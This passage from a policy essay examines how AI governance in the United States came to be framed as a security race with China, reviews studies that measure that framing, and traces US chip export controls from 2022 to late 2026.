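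In Transformer, Liu compares what executives said in advertisements, testimony, essays and official submissions with records of contracts, donations and government appointments, and interviews specialists on Chinese policy. The earliest example is from 2017, when, as The New Yorker later reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. In the Copenhagen School's terms, Altman made a securitizing move that his audience rejected.

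In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, said that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. Defense contractors had a more direct interest. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI received a $249 million contract in 2022. The contracts give Karp and Wang a motive, but they don't show that the speeches won the money, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to spend it. Liu notes that in 2019 the secretary of defense, Mark Esper, had called on technology companies to work with the military, so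 the government was also appealing to industry.

The evidence is stronger where the same argument supports unrelated requests. OpenAI's submission to the White House ahead of Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. It cited beating China as a reason to build data centers faster, buy more AI for government and loosen copyright limits on training data. The Wire China quotes OpenAI's warning that without such access to data "America loses". OpenAI can reply that data, power and customers all affect how good its models are, but the China argument would have supported nearly anything the company wanted.

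Lobbyists also took the argument to voters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, and warned there that the bill would let China take the lead. American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about protecting the country's "competitive edge". That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Its offshoot, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Capelouto, citing Wired, reports that a group backed by technology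 figures paid online influencers to present China as a threat.

People also move between companies and government. Liu points out that Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan, two of Trump's senior technology officials, came from Scale AI and Andreessen Horowitz. In the other direction, Chhabra, formerly of CSET and the Biden White House, joined Anthropic, and OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI. Ball's appointment appears in 观察者网's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report whose title begins "We can't let China catch up".

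Anthropic now does much of what a think tank does. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, it published a 5,500-word paper on competition with China, and the Mint column *Anthropic vs. China* compared the company to the early RAND Corporation. In one of the paper's scenarios for 2028, Washington fails to close loopholes that give China access to compute, so authoritarian governments end up setting the rules for AI. Jeffrey Ding's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, disputes a claim by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that China could put more talent and money into military uses even if its AI were only as good as America's. Ding replied that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy, and that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

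Liu selects statements in which executives mention China but does not count how often they argued without it, so readers cannot tell whether the race with China was their main argument or one of many. She acknowledges that some of them sincerely believe this argument. She also makes a minor error in saying that the October 2022 controls covered model weights, which the government first tried to control in January 2025. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also supports CSET, RAND and Horizon. This does not make the account wrong, but it is relevant because the account puts most of the blame on companies.

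The article also does not quite support the claim that companies mattered more than think tanks. Liu lists SCSP, CSET and RAND among the people and institutions that "appear to have shaped" official thinking in the Biden years, while companies dominate her account of the Trump administration. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in an earlier article, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that the narrative was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a description that fits CSET and the Senate as much as OpenAI.

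Other research supports part of the case against the companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023–24 "Oversight of AI" hearings, identified what it called AI nationalism, the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. The study found that both senators and executives used the idea. By 2019, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had identified the industry and the defense establishment as the most vocal proponents of the arms-race story. It has since described the story as a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. By contrast, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's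 review of the academic and policy literature, attributed the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits.

### Think tanks, companies or a consensus already in place?

The third possibility is that Washington was already hostile to China and would have treated any important technology this way. Members of both parties described AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a May 2025 hearing: Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America "has to beat China", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted "to win against China". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that falling behind on AI meant falling behind "everywhere", according to *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Homeland Security News Wire's repost of a Lawfare essay by Arbel and Tokson (2026). Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything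 and you can get it done". If she is right, lobbyists were appealing to a belief that legislators already held.

The dates rule out the simplest version of the think-tank account. Schmidt's commission is older than CSET, SCSP and Horizon, and Zuckerberg had used the argument in the Senate in April 2018, before Congress created the commission. The dates settle little else, because RAND and CNAS are older than the commission, and because companies and think tanks sometimes made the argument together. In 2017, for example, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that described AI as a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

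Most of the officials with a background at CSET left when the administration changed in 2025, but the language of an AI race stayed. Biden's officials had tried to win the race by denying China advanced chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which meant selling chips widely. Support for the race language therefore did not depend on think-tank alumni, but the content of policy did depend on who held office. This makes it more useful to trace influence through who chose the policies than through who used the race language.

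Cases where the candidate organizations wanted different things are especially informative. Chip makers wanted to keep selling to China, so their lobbying cannot explain the export controls of October 2022, but the work of former CSET staff can. By September 2025 the Trump administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, as Axios reported in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei called the sales "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su of AMD wanted to spread American technology abroad. The chip makers got much of what they wanted that time, partly because some officials already shared Sacks's view. Phenomenal World (2025) attributed the change to chip controls limiting profits, which led American technology companies to look for customers abroad. Both sides said they were helping America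 win. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* even used the race to argue against Washington's handling of export controls.

Another test of whether companies controlled the security framing came in September 2026. If they did, they should have been able to soften it when it no longer suited them. On September 12, Amodei called for slower AI development and for regulation of every American company at the frontier. Trump kept his light-touch approach, and his officials worried about losing the lead over China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. The Guardian, as summarized by 观察者网, observed that Trump was repeating what the industry had been saying for years. The test is imperfect because Amodei also said that America must not slow down so much that China could catch up, so he still treated AI development as a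 race.

Individual writers may also have carried the framing into policy. A few months after Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. 观察者网 presents the commission as taking up his logic. Aschenbrenner did not belong to a think tank and no longer worked at an AI company, though he soon started a hedge fund that invests in chips and energy. The timing is consistent with him influencing the commission, but a commission set up to study the threat from China could have reached the same conclusion without him.

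Better evidence would come from drafts, lobbying disclosures, officials' calendars and interviews, which could show who proposed a clause and who objected to it. Other industries also offer a useful comparison. Sacks told Capelouto that the "China card" has worked for products from robots to port cranes. Congress did not need fears of superintelligence, or persuasion from CSET or Anthropic, to see Chinese cranes as a security problem. An existing consensus can therefore explain why Washington was so ready to see AI as a threat from China, but not why officials singled out chipmaking equipment. On that point, the careers of a few former CSET researchers are better evidence than senators' statements.

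## How can the securitization of AI governance research be measured?

Measuring how far AI governance research has been securitized would require sorting a large number of papers by whether they treat AI as a matter of survival, then checking whether the share that do has grown. The studies published so far mostly look at government documents or news articles instead. The careers of a few former CSET researchers help explain one export rule, but they can't show how far the whole field has moved.

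### Threats and risks in 25 American texts

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyzes 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press. It uses the program Atlas.ti to label passages with 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first reading, and counts how often each code occurs. "Security" occurs 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457 and "adversary" 255.

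Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for two ways of talking about AI. In threat language, a writer names an adversary and calls for urgent action. In risk language, a writer discusses the underlying causes of harm and proposes monitoring and rules. They treat risk language as a form of securitization, so they count some texts as securitized that Corry would not. They mainly compare Biden's 2023 executive order with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They also give some figures for the 2020 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report on AI and national security.

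| Share of all codings in the document | Biden's executive order | Commission report | Congressional Research Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | not given |
| Adversary | not given | 5.5% | 6.21% |

The share of "militarization" is almost seven times as high in the commission's report as in the order, while the share of "regulation" is six times as high in the order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, which is plausible because Congress had asked the commission about defense.

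The last column of the table shows a weakness in the method. The Congressional Research Service explains issues to legislators and does not recommend policies, yet its report has four times the commission's share of "militarization", presumably because it describes what armed forces do with AI. Because the code records what a text is about, a critic who wrote at length about the dangers of military AI could score as high as a general who wanted more of it. The codes also overlap. Across all 25 texts, "militarization" occurred together with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" only 11 times, although it is meant to indicate threat language.

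Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They deliberately included texts that didn't fit their expectations, and two of the 25 had no security language of either kind. But a sample chosen this way can't show how common such language is. They also report no second coder. According to *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026), one established requirement for identifying a frame is that people other than the researcher can recognize it, which a single coder cannot show.

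Only the scientific and technical texts come close to AI governance research. Most of them present humanity as the thing in danger, such as the joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. The exceptions include Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a conservative program for government, which both put the United States first. Most texts in this group are public appeals, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary paper on auditing or liability looks like.

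### Which commission report did they code?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells date the commission's report to 2019 and cite its *Interim Report*, but they probably coded the *Final Report* of March 2021. They say that the document refers to China 696 times, which would be more than seven times a page in the 96-page interim report. The first 18 pages of that report mention China about 20 times, even counting the word "Chinese", and at that rate the whole report would have about a hundred mentions. The final report has 756 pages, so 696 mentions is a believable number.

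This affects one of their conclusions. They cautiously suggest that threat language was more common under Trump's first administration and risk language under Biden's. The *Final Report*, one of their clearest examples of threat language, came out about six weeks after Biden took office, so it would count against that pattern. It is a poor test of the idea in any case, because neither president wrote it and Congress had created the commission under Trump.

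The two reports also differ in substance. The commissioners had not taken a position on autonomous weapons in 2019, but they opposed a global ban in 2021. The interim report says that restrictions on research must be "narrowly tailored" and lists dangers that exist "irrespective of who wields the technology", such as accidents with unreliable systems. Coding the interim report might well have produced a smaller gap between the commission and the White House.

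### Which words appear near "safety"

Counting codes ignores how words relate to one another. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang tried to capture these relationships by building semantic networks, or maps of which words occur together, from official texts that the European Union, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025.

They moved a window 15 words wide through each set of texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. Then they calculated how much more often two terms met than chance would predict. If P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y, the measure is

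NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 when two terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they only appear together. Guo and Zhang also calculated each term's centrality, which is higher when a term has more connections or better-connected neighbors.

In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), and in the Chinese texts *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). The study concludes that the three governments mean different things by "safety". For the EU, a safe system is a certified product. For Washington it is reliable engineering, and for Beijing it is a system that doesn't disturb social order.

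The published window counts support the European result much better than the American one. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive sliding windows. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, so it almost certainly occurred once, near the word "safety". The same is true of "reliability", the second-ranked word. The claim that Americans understand safety as an engineering property therefore rests on one or two sentences. In the European texts, "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". In the Chinese texts, "stability" appears in 135 windows, or about nine mentions, nearly all of them close to *anquan*.

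Guo and Zhang do not say how many documents they used. In their list of leading American terms, "automated system" occurs 209 times and "security" only 25 times, and "national security" does not appear. This suggests that their American sample leaned toward consumer protection and civil rights. Including Biden's 2024 national security memorandum would probably have changed these results. They also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, although much of what they found in Europe, such as conformity assessment (checking a product against legal requirements before sale), would count as risk-based framing under the four-part test.

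### The race frame in the news

CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) measured race language in the press by searching more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*, dating from 2012 to 2019, for what it called the competition frame. This frame describes AI development as a race between governments or companies, for example as an "arms race", a "Sputnik moment" or a "battle for talent". The number of articles using the frame grew over time, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan and the American reports that people usually treat as the start of the security turn.

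The CSET researchers also recorded whether each article used the frame to urge a change of policy, used it to explain the state of the world, or criticized it. Explanation was the most common purpose. In the United States, the people most often associated with using the frame to urge change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. That is consistent with the view that companies and officials promoted the race framing together, but it doesn't show who started it.

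A larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Only 3,207 of these, or 2.6 percent, used any of four frames: competition, killer robots, mass unemployment or an economic gold rush. The competition frame was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, but even in 2020 only 1.3 percent of articles on AI used it.

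Even 1.3 percent may overstate the share of coverage about rivalry between states. Imbrie and colleagues counted an article if "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a word such as "battle", "competition" or "rivalry", and they acknowledge that this frame covers competition between companies as well as between states. The largest source was PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, with 380 of the 1,702 occurrences, against 105 for *The New York Times*. But the 20-character limit also misses sentences in which the two words are further apart. Both studies end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether race language later spread.

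### Nuclear history in research papers

One study of AI governance research itself, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations, but excluded those that argued for extending existing international law to AI weapons.

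A paper that compares AI with nuclear technology is not necessarily securitizing AI, even though nuclear weapons are the classic case of national survival. Hatz found that the comparison serves different purposes, and she divides the works into four groups, on the early control of new technologies, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Writers in the last group use a risk-based framing. They mostly discuss how regulators supervise nuclear power plants, alongside aviation and medicines, and they propose liability insurance, incident reporting and safety margins. The security group includes "Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which suggests that rival states could deter one another from seizing the lead by threatening each other's data centers.

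Some papers use nuclear history to argue against exceptional measures. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. Zaidi and Dafoe argued in 2021 that secrecy can harm an organization's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. A keyword search for "Manhattan Project" would not distinguish Ord's paper from the call for a crash program to build AGI.

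Other writers use the same history to make drastic measures thinkable. Some revive the American proposal of 1946 for an international body with a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. Such a plan would count as macrosecuritization because it aims to protect humanity, and rivals would have to submit to the same controls.

Hatz's review gives little evidence of how far the field has been securitized, because she chose only works that use the nuclear comparison and doesn't report how many fall into each group. She does see a shift over time. Earlier papers tended to examine the 1940s and the first attempts to control the atomic bomb, while more recent ones draw on later arms control treaties, inspections and regulation.

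### How to study the field itself

A better study would start by choosing papers without regard to whether they discuss security. The researchers could search the sources Hatz used for papers that combine AI with words such as "regulation", "standards" or "liability", using no security-related search terms. They would add everything on AI from a fixed list of organizations with different outlooks, such as GovAI, CSET, RAND and AI Now. They would then draw papers at random from this pool for each year from 2016 on, except in the earliest years, when the field was small and they would need to include every paper.

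Coders would then apply the four-part test to each paper. A paper counts as national securitization only if its author says that a state is in danger, names a hostile state or its agents, says that action must come before the adversary succeeds, and recommends something that ordinary rules would not allow. The coders should also record each paper's purpose, as the CSET researchers did, because only an author who recommends the measure is making a securitizing move. They would separately count papers that say humanity, rather than a state, is in danger. The coders should mark secrecy and force separately from routine vetting so that readers can apply either the Copenhagen or the Paris definition of what counts as exceptional.

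A study of papers can identify securitizing moves but not whether an audience accepts them, because that happens outside the papers. Researchers could check whether measures recommended in the papers that make such moves later appeared in a statute or an order.

Two people should code every paper without seeing its date or its author's name and employer. They will find it hardest to separate safety from security. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, to sort 883 documents from the AGORA database by theme, and the models disagreed mainly over whether a document belonged under "Safety & Security" or "National Security". A rule that protects model weights could fit either category, and coders could classify it only by its stated reasons.

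Researchers usually check agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the share of papers on which the coders agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e). The correction matters a great deal when few papers pass. Suppose two coders read 200 papers and each passes ten, but only five of these are the same papers. They agree on 190 papers, or 95 percent, but they would have agreed on 90.5 percent by chance, so kappa is only about 0.47.

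The study also needs a comparison field, such as research on governing biotechnology. Biotechnology also has both civilian and military uses, and U.S. policymakers worry about China in that field too. If security arguments increased equally in both fields, a general change in American attitudes to China is a more likely cause than anything specific to AI. Cybersecurity would be a poor comparison because it was largely a security subject from the start.

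Finally, the researchers would collect dated records of authors' employers, funders and government posts. These would show whether established researchers changed their language or whether new people arrived who already wrote that way. If an author's papers change after a move to a defense think tank, the employer may have influenced them, but if the change came first, the job may have attracted someone already persuaded. For Bigo, the jobs themselves would be evidence. A field in which many more authors hold security clearances has been securitized in his sense, even if the language of the papers has not changed.

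Published papers don't show whether authors believe what they write. Someone may mention China only because a committee would otherwise ignore the argument. Comparing what the same person writes for a journal and for Congress would give some indication, and interviews would give more. Private briefings leave no text for researchers to code, so if the strongest security arguments are made there, a study of papers will understate the shift toward security framing.

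### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers carry out this study and compare 2017 with 2025. All the numbers here are invented.

| Invented figures | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance papers in the sample | 200 | 1,000 |
| Papers that mention "national security" | 20 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| Papers that pass the full test | 4 (2%) | 40 (4%) |

The number of papers that mention "national security" has grown 25-fold because the field is five times as large and the share of papers using the phrase has risen from 10 to 50 percent. The share that passes the full test has only doubled, and because just four papers passed in 2017, that increase could easily be due to chance.

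The other 460 papers account for the gap. In 150 of them, the phrase occurs only in the name of a law, an agency or a memorandum. Another 110 describe the security framing or criticize it, and 100 argue that AI endangers humanity as a whole. The last 100 name a hostile state but recommend nothing exceptional in the Copenhagen sense. If 60 of these call for routine vetting of staff or suppliers, Bigo's definition would raise the number of passing papers from 40 to 100, or 10 percent of the field, and the choice of definition would affect the result more than eight years of change.

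The job data could change the interpretation again. If 300 of the 1,000 papers in 2025 came from organizations founded after 2017, and these accounted for 30 of the 40 that pass, then ten of the remaining 700 would pass. That is 1.4 percent, slightly less than the 2017 figure. In that case, the older organizations would not have turned toward national security, and the whole increase would come from new ones, which funders may have set up for that purpose.

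Now suppose that the share of passing papers in biotechnology governance rose from 1 to 3 percent over the same years, the same two-point increase as in AI. There would then be no reason to look for a cause specific to AI, such as lobbying by AI companies or fear of superintelligence. If the biotechnology share had stayed at 1 percent, those explanations would be worth pursuing, starting with who paid for the 30 papers.

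## Why did chip export controls become central to AI policy?

At least one idea from the AI governance literature, that a government can shape AI by controlling the chips it runs on, became binding policy on a large scale. The United States began to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022. By November 2026 it was also restricting what Chinese companies could rent in other countries.

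### The compute argument

Developers train frontier models on clusters of thousands of specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and need more of them for inference (running the finished model for users). Officials can count chips and stop them at customs because chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, whereas anyone can send an algorithm across a border in seconds.

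Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia and a handful of other American companies design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Foreign-policy specialists call such companies choke points, because a government with power over one has power over its customers. The U.S. government can block Nvidia's sales, and it also claims authority over foreign factories that use American technology.

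A government in this position can refuse to sell, which slows a rival, or it can sell on conditions, such as inspections or better protection for model weights. It is hard to do both with the same buyer, because a buyer who expects a refusal has no reason to accept inspections.

The argument for export controls can fail. A rival's engineers may learn to train good models on fewer or worse chips, buy smuggled chips, or rent computing power abroad, and their government may build up a domestic chip industry. Controls that work therefore delay a rival, but nobody knows in advance for how long.

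### From research papers to the first rules

An essay in the Cairo Review opposing the controls traces the argument for them to Bostrom's early papers on openness in AI development and to "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, which identified compute as a key factor. Washington's foreign-policy officials were separately becoming interested in choke points. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, connected the two in a fall 2022 speech that presented advanced computing as a matter of national security. This history relies mostly on similar ideas appearing in sequence, which is weaker evidence of influence than the careers of the former CSET researchers.

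On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. It also limited what Americans anywhere in the world could do to help. *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a law-firm summary on Mondaq, called the restrictions a "sea change" in export policy.

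Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip for Chinese customers that stayed just inside the limits. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS stopped relying on how fast chips exchange data and began to measure performance density, or computing power relative to a chip's size. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries through which chips might reach China. The H800 no longer qualified, so Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

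### Withdrawal, reversal and return

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which would have applied worldwide. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes its three tiers. Close allies would need no license, most other countries could expect approval within limits, and China and similar states could expect refusal. The rule also placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models.

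In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other governments. The older controls on China stayed in force.

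U.S. policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. By that summer officials had agreed to allow H20 sales, and Trump's team later arranged to take a share of the revenue. On December 8 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much stronger chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to believe that limited sales could slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead.

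BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips of the H200's class. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of the seller's shipments to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples. Buyers had to screen their own customers to keep out unauthorized remote users. The government also collected a 25 percent duty when the chips passed through the United States for inspection.

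Beijing then held up the purchases. In May 2026 Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the approved companies, which included Alibaba and ByteDance, could each buy up to 75,000 chips but had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

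The day before, BIS had released a rule on remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in someone else's data center. Exporters now need a license to supply any data center in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other states, more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

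The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, but lawyers quickly noticed that the two were similar, and one firm titled its summary *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that, unlike the diffusion rule, the new rule does not control model weights.

### Two purposes that call for different rules

Officials have mostly given a military reason for the controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says they aim to restrict China's ability to obtain technology to "modernize its military capabilities". The rationale for the diffusion rule was closer to AI safety. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries willing to accept safety and security measures.

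The two purposes overlap where a hostile army might use a dangerous model. Elsewhere they lead to different policies.

| | Military advantage | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who should go without chips? | China and other hostile states | Any developer with poor safeguards, including American ones |
| Which uses matter? | Weapons, intelligence, military supercomputers | Training or running models that could cause a catastrophe |
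| Who should set the limits? | The United States and its allies | A body that rivals also accept |
| When could the limits end? | When the rivalry eases | When developers can show that their models are safe |

The military and safety arguments for chip controls can lead to different decisions. Washington would refuse chips to a Chinese laboratory on military grounds even if the lab tested its models carefully and guarded the weights, because the Chinese army might later take over its work. On safety grounds, that lab might be a better customer than a careless company in Texas, which American export controls don't affect as long as its chips stay in the country. A small cluster that simulates missile flight matters a great deal to a military planner, but someone worried about superintelligence could ignore it because it could not train a frontier model.

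*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for pausing dangerous AI development, includes chip controls designed for safety. A council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would decide how many chips each actor and country could buy. The plan is modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. China is not a member of Wassenaar, which illustrates how hard it would be to persuade rivals to accept a common authority.

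*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip export controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. This gap matters more for safety than for military advantage, because published weights are also available to people whom neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to have them.

If Dafoe is right about close races, slowing China could serve both purposes, but only if American companies spend the extra time on safety. No export rule has required them to do so.

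By 2026 officials were also giving a commercial reason. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Military concerns alone don't easily explain one detail of the January rule. BIS would consider a Chinese company's application to install H200s in Beijing on its merits, but would presume a refusal if the company wanted the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia. This makes more sense if the main concern was controlling the chips' route, since chips bound for Beijing had to pass through the United States, where officials could inspect them and collect the duty.

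### An extraordinary measure or ordinary trade law?

Three of the four questions in the test have clear answers. The government says it is protecting the United States, names China as the main threat, and acts quickly, often putting rules into force before the public has commented on them. The answer to the fourth question, whether the government is using exceptional means, is less clear.

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, part of the same defense authorization act that created Eric Schmidt's commission. Congress exempted these rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment, so BIS could lawfully move quickly, and Congress had allowed this years before anyone was trying to restrict AI chips. On the strict Copenhagen reading, the controls of 2022 and 2023 used an ordinary power on a very large scale.

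In 2026, the government changed who could use a commercial product worldwide without publishing a rule. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on July 1, with tighter guardrails.

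The other was the remote-access rule. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export at all. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS acted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS called the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since it regulates what happens to American chips after their sale. If a court rejected that argument, the rule would be a good example of officials claiming a power on security grounds that the empowering audience had only partly granted.

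China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

Much else about the controls looks like ordinary bargaining. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, BIS suspended the rule for a year six weeks later, after Trump and Xi had met in South Korea and China had suspended its own limits on rare earth exports. Governments do not usually trade away protection from a threat to their survival, or allow the threat in exchange for a 25 percent duty, yet officials sometimes talked about survival in the same month that they negotiated over tariffs.

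Bigo would pay more attention to administrative routines, which on his account would be enough to make the chip trade a security matter, whatever the courts decide about remote access. Data centers must now identify their customers' ultimate owners, and an exporter whose customer can't provide this information must presume a violation. Some suppliers must report to BIS every month. In 2025 BIS warned that anyone in the world who used certain Huawei chips risked breaking US law.

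### What the controls have done

*5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, repeats an estimate that smugglers moved $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs to restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. That is about two-fifths of what Nvidia later sold to China under license in its quarter to October 2026, though smugglers' prices make the comparison rough. On October 1, 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Investigators worked out the routes from shipping and payment records long after the chips had left.

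Chinese companies could rent computing power without smuggling chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of several American cloud companies, and that Malaysia had built around three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and block access through the cloud, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, is one response to the problem.

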